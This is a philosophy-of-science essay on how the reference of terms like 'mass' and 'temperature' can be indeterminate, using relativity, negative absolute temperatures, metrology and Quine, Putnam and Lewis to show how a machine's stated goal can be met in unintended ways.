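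Relativistic mass also depends on the observer's frame of reference. An observer who passes the chamber at $0.6c$, moving in the same direction as one of the approaching bodies, measures that body as at rest and the other as moving at about $0.88c$. For this observer, the total relativistic mass is 3.125 kg, although the proper mass of the whole is still 2.5 kg. A goal stated in relativistic mass therefore has to specify a frame of reference, just as the ferry company had to specify which speed it meant.

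These differences are negligible at everyday speeds. If each body moves towards the other at 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, their total relativistic mass is 2.00000000000001 kg, so the three readings agree to thirteen decimal places. Even for the Earth, which moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, proper and relativistic mass differ by only five parts in a billion. In metrologists' terms, the goal's definitional uncertainty is about $10^{-14}$ kg at motorway speed and half a kilogram at $0.6c$. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider have reached a relativistic mass about 7,000 times their proper mass, so a goal about the mass circulating there would be ambiguous by that factor.

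A stated tolerance makes the goal more robust. If the physicist of 1850 had written "2 kg, give or take a gram", the choice among the three readings would not have affected whether two approaching bodies met the goal until each was moving at about 9,500 kilometres per second.

Tolerances also bear on an objection David Papineau made in 1979. Field thought many of today's scientific terms are indeterminate too. If so, "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" may each have several candidate referents, and Papineau saw no reason to suppose that any of Newton's sentences are true on all of them. Ryan agrees, and extends the objection to Devitt, who treats full reference as the special case in which a term has only one partial referent. The objection seems right about exact statements but is weaker against "between 1.21 and 1.22 kg", which is true as long as every candidate quantity, including those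 nobody has thought of, has a value in that range. We have good evidence of that for objects on a pan balance, but not for conditions in which nobody has tested the theory.

### The case for proper mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977. According to Ryan, they argued that Newton had referred to proper mass, and that "mass" is not ambiguous in modern physics, where it refers only to proper mass. They accepted that partial reference is possible in principle but denied that Newton's term was an example.

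Many physicists today would agree with them about modern usage. The physics website Of Particular Significance argues that people who treat Einstein's theory as Newton's with relativistic mass added will make all sorts of mistakes, because "force equals mass times acceleration" does not always hold for relativistic mass. This main point is correct, but the site reverses the exception. The formula does hold for a force at right angles to the motion, where the ratio of force to acceleration is $\gamma m$, the relativistic mass. For a force along the direction of motion, the ratio is $\gamma^3 m$. A 1 kg body moving at $0.6c$ therefore resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg and a push from behind as if it were 1.95 kg. For someone who had learned "mass" as the ratio of force to acceleration, the word would no longer pick out one number for each body.

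Newton's formula for momentum can also be saved without relativistic mass. The product $\gamma m v$ can be read as $(\gamma m) \times v$ or as $m \times (\gamma v)$. Physicists call $\gamma v$ proper velocity. It is the distance a body covers in the laboratory divided by the time that passes on a clock it carries. For a body moving at $0.6c$, it is $0.75c$. Momentum is then proper mass times proper velocity, and step 1 of Field's argument fails. But Newton believed that all good clocks keep the same time, so he had no more reason to mean proper velocity than ordinary velocity. This reply seems only to move the indeterminacy from "mass" to "velocity".

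If Earman and Fine are right, the goal of 1850 was about proper mass from the start, and a machine that adds up relativistic masses is pursuing the wrong quantity. But the goal would still be ambiguous between the sum of the bodies' proper masses and the proper mass of the whole, which differ by half a kilogram when the bodies approach head-on. Their argument is also a weak basis for interpreting an old instruction to the extent that it rests on what physicists now prefer. Relativistic mass was much more common in textbooks in the first half of the twentieth century, and it would be strange if the referent of a goal written in 1850 depended on whether someone consulted a physicist in 1930 or today.

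### Different uses of one word

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that different uses of a scientific term can refer to different things. On his account, as Ryan describes it, a word has a "reference potential", which is the set of events in which people attached the word to something by pointing or by description. Each use of the word traces back to one of these events. An interpreter works out which one from the context and by supposing that the speaker thinks much as we would in his place. When a word has several such events, its use depends on the hypothesis that they all involved the same thing. If that hypothesis is false, people have to revise their use of the word.

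For Newton, this would mean that "mass" referred to relativistic mass when he calculated momentum and perhaps to proper mass when he discussed the quantity of matter in a body. Each use would then have a definite referent instead of Field's divided one. This seems to make old goals easier to interpret, but a difficulty arises when a goal uses the word twice.

Suppose 1 kg pellets fly into and out of a chamber at $0.6c$, and a machine has to keep the mass entering equal to the mass leaving. In the notes, the designer explains mass at the inlet as the quantity of matter in a pellet, and mass at the outlet as the momentum a pellet delivers to a plate, divided by its speed. If "mass" means proper mass throughout, or relativistic mass throughout, the machine should release one pellet for each one that enters. But if each use of the word refers to the quantity given in its own explanation, a pellet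 counts as 1 kg on the way in and 1.25 kg on the way out. The machine then meets its goal by releasing four pellets for every five that enter, so the chamber fills up.

Kitcher would sensibly tell the designer to revise her terms once she knew that the two explanations pick out different quantities. Until then, every word in her goal would refer to something definite, but nobody would want the result. With the bare instruction "keep the total mass in the chamber at 2 kg", an interpreter may instead find nothing in the context that connects "mass" to one event rather than another. Field's account would then apply, and it would be indeterminate which quantity the word refers to.

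### Kuhn and the change of referent

Thomas Kuhn made a stronger claim than any of these. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he wrote that the referents of Einstein's concepts are "by no means identical" with those of the Newtonian concepts that have the same names (quoted in Norton 2010, *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*). Kuhn's reason was that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. Physicists can measure both in the same way at low speeds, but Kuhn insisted that even then we must not think of them as the same. In his later account, the symbols in the new laws distinguish situations that the old vocabulary treated as the same, so nobody can translate the old statements exactly, although a historian can learn both languages.

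On this view, the goal of 1850 cannot be carried over into a relativistic model, and somebody who understood both theories would have to write a new goal. This is hard to accept when the chamber contains two bodies at rest, because every instrument gives the same reading as before and the machine would have to do exactly what it had always done.

Norton argues that Kuhn's conclusion follows only if the possible referents are so close together that a small change in the theory moves a term from one to the next. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. We conclude that there are ten coins, because 10.2 coins is impossible, and the small error doesn't change the count. Norton thinks that Newton's slightly wrong description of mass likewise picked out the right quantity, because no other quantity came close to fitting it. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon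 the same mass, and that mass appears in laws of the same form, apart from errors almost too small to measure.

This is a good answer to Kuhn, but it doesn't answer Field. Relativity has two quantities that agree at low speeds, so the agreement cannot show which one Newton's term referred to. Norton illustrates a crowded space with the functions $y = x$ and $y = \sin x$, which are distinct but almost the same near zero. Proper and relativistic mass behave the same way as a body's speed approaches zero.

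Other philosophers have looked for a position between sameness and a complete break. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, defends a theorem that, under certain conditions, the expressions responsible for an old theory's success correspond to expressions in its successor, within the domain where both theories succeed. Classical and relativistic mass are one of his examples. For a goal, this would support carrying "2 kg" over for slow bodies, but would not guarantee that it carries over for fast ones. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* is similarly cautious about Kuhn. It concludes that natural kind terms can change their referents, but that those who attribute such changes to changes of theory have not established the link.

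### When imprecision does no harm

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, took a more relaxed view of imprecise terms. He supposed that a theoretical term refers to whatever uniquely plays a certain role in a theory, and he admitted that scientists rarely settle which of their assumptions define that role. Some assumptions definitely belong to the definition, some definitely don't, and others are doubtful. He argued that this usually doesn't affect what the term refers to. If the assumptions that definitely belong pick out exactly one thing, and that thing also satisfies all the doubtful ones, the term refers to it whichever doubtful ones we include.

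In one of his examples, the definition of "atom" includes three conditions: atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, each element has its own kind, and atoms combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether the definition also includes having a nucleus is undecided, but nobody needs to decide, because everything that meets the three conditions has a nucleus. A goal about the number of atoms in a jar would be safe for the same reason.

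Papineau listed "mass" among the exceptions. The Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter fits both rest mass and relativistic mass, so physicists need further criteria to single one out. The obvious criteria are Newton's claims about momentum and about motion. Adding either claim would leave one quantity, but adding both would leave none.

Papineau's test spares someone writing a goal from defining every term exactly. She only has to ask whether the loosest and strictest reasonable definitions pick out the same thing. But the answer can change without warning. In 1850 "mass" would have passed the test by every standard available, and Papineau's assurance that most imprecise terms are harmless doesn't help her identify today's exceptions.

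When a term does fail, Papineau thinks there is generally no objective reason to refine it in one direction rather than another. Physicists once believed that electricity and caloric (the supposed substance of heat) were both fluids. Both beliefs were wrong, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau suspects that such outcomes depend on whether the scientists responsible wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it.

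A goal is easier to refine than a theory in this respect, because it was written for a purpose. If the physicist of 1850 was worried about overloading the floor, he should choose the proper mass of the whole, since that determines what a scale under the chamber would read. If he wanted to keep track of raw material, he would do better to count protons and neutrons. Their number stays the same when the two bodies collide, while the sum of the proper masses goes up by half a kilogram.

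## Temperature: definition, measurement and the limits of both

The quantities that people call temperature can differ by hundreds of degrees or more, whereas proper and relativistic mass differ noticeably only at speeds that few machines will ever encounter. Physicists can observe these temperature differences without any new theory. A designer who writes "keep this region at 20 °C" could mean at least three of the quantities called temperature.

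### Three quantities called temperature

She could mean the reading on a thermometer. She could also mean the average kinetic energy of the particles in the region. In a gas at temperature $T$, a particle has on average $\frac{1}{2}kT$ of kinetic energy for each independent direction in which it can move, which physicists call a degree of freedom. Here $k$ is the Boltzmann constant. Or she could mean the thermodynamic quantity, which physicists define through entropy:

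$$S = k \ln W, \qquad \frac{1}{T} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial E}$$

The temperature $T$ of a body is defined by $1/T = \partial S/\partial E$, where $E$ is its energy, $S = k_B \ln W$ is its entropy, and $W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements open to it at that energy. On this definition, a cold body is one that gains a lot of entropy from a little extra energy. When two bodies touch, energy flows to the one with the larger $\partial S/\partial E$, because it gains more entropy than the other loses. The flow stops when the two values are equal, as we expect of temperature.

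All three quantities agree closely for the air in a room, but any two of them can differ in other conditions. A thermometer in direct sunlight may read 35 °C when the air is at 25 °C, because the bulb absorbs sunlight and the reading depends on the bulb's temperature. The particles of the thin upper atmosphere, 400 kilometres up, move about as fast as those of a gas at 1,000 °C. A thermometer there in the Earth's shadow would read far below freezing, because too few particles strike it to replace the heat it radiates away.

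In an ordinary copper wire at 20 °C, the free electrons have the average kinetic energy that gas particles would have at over 30,000 K, because quantum mechanics prevents the electrons from crowding into the lowest energy states. A machine that equated temperature with kinetic energy would register these electrons as far too hot, and cooling the wire would hardly change the reading. In *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021) complain that even good books on the philosophy of science identify temperature with average kinetic energy. That identity holds only for a special, though very important, class of systems, and Kripke wisely avoided the problem by leaving temperature out of his discussion of heat.

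### When a lower number means a hotter body

A consequence of the thermodynamic definition can make a simple safety limit fail. In some systems, each particle can be in a lower or an upper energy level, separated by an energy $\Delta$. With four such particles, there is one arrangement with none in the upper level, four with one, six with two, four with three, and one with all four. Adding energy therefore increases the number of arrangements until half the particles are in the upper level, then reduces it.

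In a large system with $n_1$ particles in the lower level and $n_2$ in the upper, moving one more particle up multiplies $W$ by about $n_1/n_2$. The entropy changes by $k\ln(n_1/n_2)$ and the energy by $\Delta$, so

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{k}{\Delta}\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{n_2}{n_1} = e^{-\Delta/kT}$$

If the upper level holds three times as many particles as the lower, then $T = -\Delta/(k\ln 3)$, which is below absolute zero. Yet the system is hotter than any body at a positive temperature. The system gains entropy when it loses energy, and an ordinary body gains entropy when it receives energy, so energy always flows from the system to the body.

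Suppose a designer wants to stop such a system from getting too hot and writes "stay below 300 K". The table below shows what happens if $\Delta/k$ is 100 K. Energy increases from top to bottom.

| Share in the upper level | $T$ (K) | $1/T$ (per K) | Is $T$ below 300 K? | Is $1/T$ above 1/300 per K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91 | 0.0110 | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 247 | 0.0041 | Yes | Yes |
| 45% | 498 | 0.0020 | No | No |
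| 50% | infinite | 0 | No | No |
| 55% | −498 | −0.0020 | Yes | No |
| 75% | −91 | −0.0110 | Yes | No |

A machine that finds the system at 498 K can bring it back within the limit by adding energy. Once more than half of the particles are in the upper level, $T$ is negative, which meets the goal as written.

A limit on $1/T$ fixes this, because $1/T$ falls steadily as the energy rises. Baldovin and colleagues note that energy flows from smaller to larger $1/T$ whatever the signs, and that physicists use $T$ only for historical reasons. Requiring $1/T$ to be above 1/300 per kelvin is the same as requiring $T$ to be between 0 and 300 K. So the designer could have fixed her goal by adding "and above absolute zero", but she would probably have thought those words redundant.

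### Experiments at negative temperature

Most matter cannot reach a negative temperature, because kinetic energy normally has no upper limit and adding energy always makes more arrangements possible. In 1956 the physicist Norman Ramsey set out three conditions a system must meet to have a negative temperature: its parts must be in equilibrium with one another, its energy must have a maximum, and it must have no thermal contact with anything that fails the first two conditions.

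Edward Purcell and Robert Pound had already met these conditions in 1951 with the atomic nuclei in a crystal of lithium fluoride. The nuclei behave like small magnets, whose directions physicists call spins. According to Baldovin and colleagues, the spins interact with one another within about a hundred-thousandth of a second but take minutes to exchange energy with the rest of the crystal. Purcell and Pound let the spins line up with a strong magnetic field and then reversed the field faster than the spins could follow. This left most spins pointing in the high-energy direction and kept the spins as a whole at a negative temperature for several minutes.

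During those minutes the spins were at a negative temperature while the rest of the crystal was at room temperature. The goal "Keep the crystal below 300 K" could then have referred to either temperature, and a thermometer touching the surface would have measured only the room temperature.

In *Negative Absolute Temperature for Motional Degrees of Freedom* (2012), Braun and colleagues reported a negative temperature for moving atoms. They held very cold potassium atoms in a lattice of laser light, which put a ceiling on the atoms' kinetic energy, and then switched the forces between the atoms from repulsion to attraction. The atoms gathered near the maximum kinetic energy and stayed there for hundreds of milliseconds, much longer than an atom takes to hop between neighbouring lattice sites. Other groups have seen vortices in superfluids form the large clusters that theory predicts at negative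 temperature.

But a negative number from the two-level formula doesn't always indicate a negative temperature. In a working laser, an outside power source keeps more atoms in an upper level than in a lower one. The formula gives a negative $T$ for these atoms, but the laser as a whole is not in equilibrium, so it has no single temperature. A goal about "the temperature of the laser" could lack a referent even though the machine could always calculate a number for it. *Toward a Thermodynamic Framework for Dissipative Solitons* (2026) makes a similar distinction for light pulses that continually gain and lose energy. The review does not interpret a change of sign in one of its own quantities as a negative absolute temperature, and contrasts this case with light in an optical fibre that has settled into a negative-temperature equilibrium.

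### Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's entropy

Some physicists deny that any of these temperatures were negative. Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, attribute the negative values to the definition of entropy. The usual definition, named after Boltzmann, counts the arrangements at a given energy. An alternative from J. Willard Gibbs counts those at that energy or below. As the energy of the four particles above rises, Boltzmann's count goes 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, while Gibbs's goes 1, 5, 11, 15, 16. Gibbs's count can never fall as energy rises, so the temperature derived from it can never be negative.

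Dunkel and Hilbert mainly argue that temperature, entropy and pressure must fit together as thermodynamics requires. They consider a single quantum particle with energy $E$ in a one-dimensional box of length $L$. The particle pushes outwards on the walls with a force of $2E/L$, which follows from how its energy changes with $L$. Gibbs's entropy gives this result, but Boltzmann's gives $-2E/L$, as if the particle were pulling the walls inwards. Dunkel and Hilbert conclude that Braun and colleagues measured an "effective" temperature instead of the absolute one, because the curve they fitted to their data contains Boltzmann's version of temperature.

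Daan Frenkel and Patrick Warren replied in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* (2014) that Gibbs's entropy can violate a more basic requirement, that two bodies in thermal equilibrium have the same temperature. For 100 of the two-level particles with 75% in the upper level, and $\Delta/k$ still at 100 K, the Gibbs temperature is about 500 million kelvin. For 200 particles with the same share in the upper level, it is about 350 trillion kelvin. Yet on average no energy would flow between the two groups if they touched, and Boltzmann's definition gives both the same temperature, about −91 K.

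The particle in the box is also less damaging than it looks, because thermodynamics mainly describes large systems. Frenkel and Warren showed that Boltzmann's entropy meets Dunkel and Hilbert's consistency condition when the number of particles is large. *In defence of negative temperature* (2015) maintains that both entropies must obey the same consistency relation. *The stumbling block of the Gibbs entropy* (2015) adds that negative temperatures seem unstable only because we are surrounded by ordinary matter, which has no upper limit on its energy. If every system had a maximum energy, physicists could build thermometers for negative temperatures in the usual way.

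There is also experimental evidence. Anatole Abragam and Warren Proctor put two sets of nuclear spins in contact, one at zero energy and the other at maximum energy, and the two sets came to share the energy equally. Baldovin and colleagues report that Douglas Abraham and Oliver Penrose showed that Boltzmann's entropy predicts this result, while Gibbs's would allow the energy to move back and forth between the two sets.

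For large systems, the replies seem more convincing than the criticisms. Some critics still object that a system that must be isolated from its surroundings is not truly in equilibrium, but that depends on how equilibrium is defined. Baldovin and colleagues prefer Boltzmann's temperature but call the choice "a matter of taste", since both sides accept the same observations.

When 75% of the particles are in the upper level, the goal "stay below 300 K" is met on Boltzmann's definition of temperature but badly violated on Gibbs's. If the designer's term "temperature" means Boltzmann's quantity, it refers, but her goal is misspecified because she assumed that a lower number always meant a colder body. If nothing determines which quantity she meant, reference has failed. Requiring $1/T$ to stay above 1/300 avoids the question. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) proves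 that in very large systems the two temperatures coincide where Boltzmann's is positive, and that Gibbs's $1/T$ is zero where Boltzmann's is negative. Neither zero nor a negative number is above 1/300, so whether the repaired goal is met does not depend on the definition.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Ordinary thermometers have a problem older than any of these theories, which is that different liquids give different readings at the same temperature. Early instrument makers marked 0 where the liquid stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, then divided the space between into equal parts. Thermometers made this way agree at both ends but not in the middle. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives readings of 44 for an alcohol thermometer and 26 for a water thermometer when a mercury thermometer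 reads 50. If someone replaced the mercury thermometer in a controller set to 50 with a water thermometer, the controller would heat its bath until mercury read about 69.

To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would need to measure the temperature with a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"), and it arises whenever people infer a quantity they can't observe from one they can. According to Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernst Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly. On his view, "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid by convention.

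In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without settling this by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This was a good reason to reject mercury as the standard, but it didn't prove that air was right, since instruments of one type can share an error. The notes from NYU describe a similar situation with very hot furnaces, whose temperature the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured by how much small pieces of clay shrank. According to Chang, each of his critics' alternatives was as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

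Realists about temperature reply that agreement between very different instruments would be a strange coincidence if nothing real were causing it. They can also explain what makes one thermometer more accurate than another, which is hard to do on Mach's view. The realist case became stronger in the mid-nineteenth century, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. His definition doesn't depend on any particular liquid or gas, so physicists could calculate how far a real gas thermometer should deviate from it and correct the readings.

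### Bridgman's operationalism

Percy Bridgman, an American physicist, produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing pressure gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it. This view, called operationalism, implies that two different ways of measuring define two different concepts, which should strictly have different names. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name when the results agreed wherever both methods worked, but only as a practical convenience.

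Operationalism almost guarantees that the terms in a machine's goal refer to something. If "temperature" means the reading of this mercury thermometer, the term stays definite however much the machine's theory of physics changes. De Blanc considered something similar when he discussed defining an agent's utility over its inputs. But as Chang describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Donald Gillies pointed out that a method of measurement is automatically valid if it defines the concept. A machine that warmed the thermometer bulb with a small lamp and left the room cold would fully meet its goal, and nobody could object that the reading was false.

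Another objection to operationalism, made by the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that it would produce an endless supply of temperature concepts, one for each way of measuring temperature, when science aims to connect its results in a simple system. Under operationalism, an owner who replaced a broken mercury thermometer with an electronic one would be giving her machine a new goal. But Bridgman's warning that a concept doesn't automatically extend beyond the conditions in which people first measured it applies well to the designer who wrote "stay below 300 K" with only ordinary matter in mind.

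### Measurands and practical scales

Metrologists distinguish an instrument's indication, such as "35" on a display in the sun, from the measurement result, such as "the air is at 25 °C, give or take a degree". To get from the indication to the result, they need a model of how the sunlight, the instrument and the air affect each other. They also need a precisely stated measurand, because the word "temperature" is not precise enough on its own.

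"The temperature of this room" is a poor measurand. If the air is 18 °C near the floor and 23 °C near the ceiling, any value in between could count as the room's temperature, so the definitional uncertainty is about five degrees. JCGM notes that any change in the detail of the description changes this uncertainty. If the designer specifies the air one metre above the floor in the middle of the room, averaged over ten minutes, she might reduce the range to a few tenths of a degree.

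The vocabulary published by NPL India accordingly refers to a measurand's "set of true quantity values", in the plural. This resembles Field's idea of a term with several partial referents, but metrologists also report the width of the set and ask whether it is small enough for the purpose. Their approach works best when the candidate values form a narrow range. The lithium fluoride crystal had two temperatures with nothing in between, so a wider tolerance would not have helped. The designer would have had to say which part of the crystal she meant.

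Even a carefully defined measurand may not specify which temperature scale the value is on. Direct measurements of thermodynamic temperature are slow and difficult, so most laboratories use practical scales, which assign values to reproducible states such as the freezing points of metals and prescribe instruments for measuring temperatures in between. According to the *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019), a guide from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), these scales define "new temperature quantities" that closely approximate thermodynamic temperature. The fixed-point values remain exact on a scale while it is in force, even if later research shows that they differ slightly from the thermodynamic temperatures.

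Metrologists write $T_{90}$ for temperature on the scale adopted in 1990, which starts at 0.65 K, and $T_{2000}$ for temperature on a provisional scale that runs from 0.9 mK to 1 K. Laboratories may use either scale between 0.65 K and 1 K, so "hold the sample at 0.8 K" could refer to thermodynamic temperature $T$, to $T_{90}$ or to $T_{2000}$. Metrologists follow Bridgman's advice by giving the scales different symbols, but they don't share his doubt that different procedures measure one quantity. They treat both scales as approximations to $T$ and publish estimates of the difference between $T$ and $T_{90}$. At room temperature the difference is a few thousandths of a degree, which is too small to matter for a thermostat.

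### The kelvin after 2019

Until 20 May 2019, the kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature of the triple point of water, where ice, liquid water and vapour coexist. In Kripke's terms, metrologists had fixed the unit with a sample. The sample needed a fuller description because natural water contains varying amounts of heavy hydrogen and oxygen, which slightly shift the triple point. The international committee in charge did not specify until 2005 which mixture "water" meant.

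The new definition sets the Boltzmann constant, $k$, at exactly $1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, so one kelvin is the change in temperature that changes $kT$ by that many joules. The InK2 consortium's *InK2 statement concerning the redefined kelvin* (2019) points out that the definition doesn't depend on the properties of any material or require any particular method. Laboratories can still use the practical scales, but as Machin, Sadli and colleagues explain, they can now also trace a temperature directly to the new definition.

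The May 2019 redefinition of the kelvin fixed the value of the Boltzmann constant $k$. Metrologists chose that value so that their best estimate for the triple point of water would remain 273.16 K, but they could not guarantee that the old and new definitions agree exactly. The triple point, which was exact under the old definition, now has the relative uncertainty that $k$ had before, 3.7 parts in ten million, or about 0.1 mK. "Hold this cell at 273.16 K" and "hold this cell at the triple point of water" were therefore the same instruction before the change, but may now differ by about that amount.

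Strictly, "kelvin" probably changed its referent when the unit was redefined, because the old and new units are very unlikely to be exactly the same size. But the possible shift is far too small to affect a goal such as "keep this region at 20 °C", and metrologists had measured how large it could be before they made the change. The physicist of 1850 had no such estimate for "mass". The kind of quantity also stayed the same, because both definitions give a unit of thermodynamic temperature.

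However, the redefinition did not make that kind of quantity any more precise. The BIPM explains thermodynamic temperature as a measure of the average thermal energy per degree of freedom, which doesn't fit Purcell and Pound's spins. Fixing the value of $k$ also gives no reason to choose Boltzmann's temperature over Gibbs's, or the reverse, because both use the same constant.

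## Why accurate prediction does not settle reference

Physicists who disagree about Boltzmann's and Gibbs's temperatures accept the same observations, so observations alone cannot show which quantity "temperature" refers to. The philosopher W. V. Quine, and later Putnam, argued that the same is true of every word. They thought a theory could predict everything anyone will ever observe and still leave open what its terms refer to. If they were right, a machine might predict every thermometer reading and still not use "temperature" to refer to what its designer means by it.

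### Rabbits and stand-ins

Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist will write down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the linguist cannot tell by more pointing which of these the speaker means. The linguist assumes that a short word probably stands for a whole, lasting object. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine called this assumption "his own imposition", though a very sensible one.

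Quine had a more general argument, which uses what he called proxy functions. A proxy function assigns every object a stand-in that no other object shares. Reynolds (1994) explains in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* that Quine reinterpreted each predicate to be true of the stand-ins for the things it was originally true of, and left the wording of every sentence unchanged.

For example, suppose a world contains only a boiler at 80 °C, a tank at 60 °C and a pipe at 40 °C, and the boiler heats the tank. Let the tank stand in for the boiler, the pipe for the tank, and the boiler for the pipe.

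| Term | Ordinary referent | Shifted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Boiler" | the boiler | the tank |
| "Tank" | the tank | the pipe |
| "Pipe" | the pipe | the boiler |
| "heats" | holds from boiler to tank | holds from tank to pipe |
| "temperature" | boiler 80, tank 60, pipe 40 | tank 80, pipe 60, boiler 40 |

"The temperature of Tank is 60 °C" is true on the ordinary reading because the tank is at 60 °C. It is true on the shifted reading because the pipe has a shifted temperature of 60. "Boiler heats Tank" is also true on both, and "Pipe is hotter than Boiler" is false on both. The same goes for sentences about "something" or "everything", since whenever an object satisfies a condition on the ordinary reading, its stand-in satisfies it on the shifted one. If $f(x)$ is the stand-in for $x$, $T$ is temperature and $T^*$ is shifted temperature, then

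$$T^*(f(x)) = T(x)$$

New measurements do not distinguish between the two readings. If the tank cools to 55 °C, the pipe's shifted temperature falls to 55 °C at the same moment, so "Tank is at 55 °C" becomes true on both.

Reynolds objects that the evidence for the two readings differs slightly. In his example, Mount Everest stands in for London. Someone who became convinced that Everest had never existed would still accept "London is foggy", but would reject a translation that mentions London's stand-in. This is a fair objection to Quine's claim that the two translations are equally good, but both readings still make the same sentences true.

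"Keep Tank at 60 °C" requires the same behaviour on both readings, because the pipe's shifted temperature is 60 °C only when the tank's ordinary temperature is. The difference between the readings matters when people interpret the terms one at a time. Suppose an engineer correctly identifies a controller variable as standing for the tank, but connects it to another variable that she takes for temperature and that actually tracks shifted temperature. The tank's shifted temperature is the boiler's ordinary temperature, so the controller will cool the boiler to 60 °C.

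A related argument, which Kripke found in Wittgenstein, is more worrying for goals because it affects whole sentences. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* gives the usual example of "quadding", an operation that gives the same results as adding except for extremely large numbers, where it always gives 5. Nobody has done a sum with such large numbers, so people's past use of "plus" fits both operations. We could similarly invent a quantity that equals temperature in all the conditions anyone has measured and something else everywhere else. Physics has a real example, since proper and relativistic mass were related in just this way in 1850.

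### Putnam's argument from models

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, tried to show that no amount of evidence or theory could settle reference. He imagined a list of the correct value of every measurable physical magnitude at every point in space and time whose coordinates are fractions. This is far more than anyone could know. He used a theorem of logic to show that a theory that agrees with the whole list still has interpretations nobody intended.

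In his version for the terms of physical science, words such as "red" and "touches" have fixed meanings for everything people can observe. The theory is ideal: it never makes a false prediction, and scientists could not reasonably ask for a better one. If it is consistent, there are many ways to assign referents to its remaining terms, such as "electron", that make all of it true. If any interpretation that makes the theory true and fits the observations counts as the right one, then an ideal theory can't be false, whatever the world is like.

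*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) shows without advanced logic that if we are free to choose the referents, almost any world that contains enough things can make almost any consistent theory true. Lewis thought this conclusion was plainly absurd and looked for the mistake behind it. He blamed global descriptivism, the view that all our terms get their referents together, from the requirement that our total theory be true. A detective can use a description to introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" because the other words in the description already refer to something. We can't introduce all our words this way at once, because there would be no words that already had referents.

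### "Just more theory"

The natural reply is that causes fix reference. "Temperature" refers to the quantity that makes thermometers rise and fall, and shifted temperature does not. Kulic (2007), in *Reference and Reinterpretation*, defends this reply with an example that Quine had used for the opposite purpose. A driver points at the fuel gauge to show that the tank is full. We can't tell from the gesture alone whether he means the needle or the petrol, but we can figure it out if we know how gauges work and what people use them for.

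Putnam had anticipated this reply. A causal theory of reference is a set of sentences, so adding it to our theory is "just adding more theory", and the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. In the three-object world, we could add that the temperature of Tank causes the reading on a certain dial. This sentence is also true under the shifted interpretation, as long as we shift "causes" too. Putnam thought that "causes" could fix the reference of other words only if something had already fixed its own reference to one definite relation, and he saw nothing that could do so.

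Lewis, following Devitt, answered that this is a mistake about what a constraint is. The causal theorist requires that the referent of "temperature" actually cause the readings, not that the sentence "temperature causes the readings" come out true on some interpretation. Similarly, if an electrician runs a wire from a sensor on a boiler tank to the controller, reinterpreting the wire's label does not change what the wire is connected to.

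A sceptic can ask what the words "wire" and "runs to" refer to, and then ask the same about the words in the answer. Lewis conceded that nobody can win this exchange, but he thought this shows something about the rules of debate, not about reference. His reply seems right. Putnam concluded instead that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". He proposed that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, so no separate link between words and the world needs explaining. For a controller, the practical result is much the same as on the causal view, since on both views its variables mean what they do because of how people use them.

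The causal constraint rules out the pipe as the referent of "Tank". It helps much less in choosing between two candidates that are both causally involved, such as charge and potential, or proper and relativistic mass.

### Lewis's eligible referents

Lewis also looked for a constraint that does not depend on causes. He suggested that only a few of the countless ways of grouping things follow real similarities and differences in nature, and that these make better referents. Silver things have more in common than metal things, and metal things have far more in common than an arbitrary collection. He considered the fundamental physical properties the most eligible referents, and gave mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks as examples. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the fundamental ones.

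On this proposal, the best interpretation of a language balances how well it fits what speakers say with how eligible its referents are. Shifted temperature fits our sentences as well as temperature does, but it is less eligible because defining it requires the definition of temperature plus a list of which object stands in for which. Temperature is therefore the better interpretation, and adding is better than quadding for the same reason.

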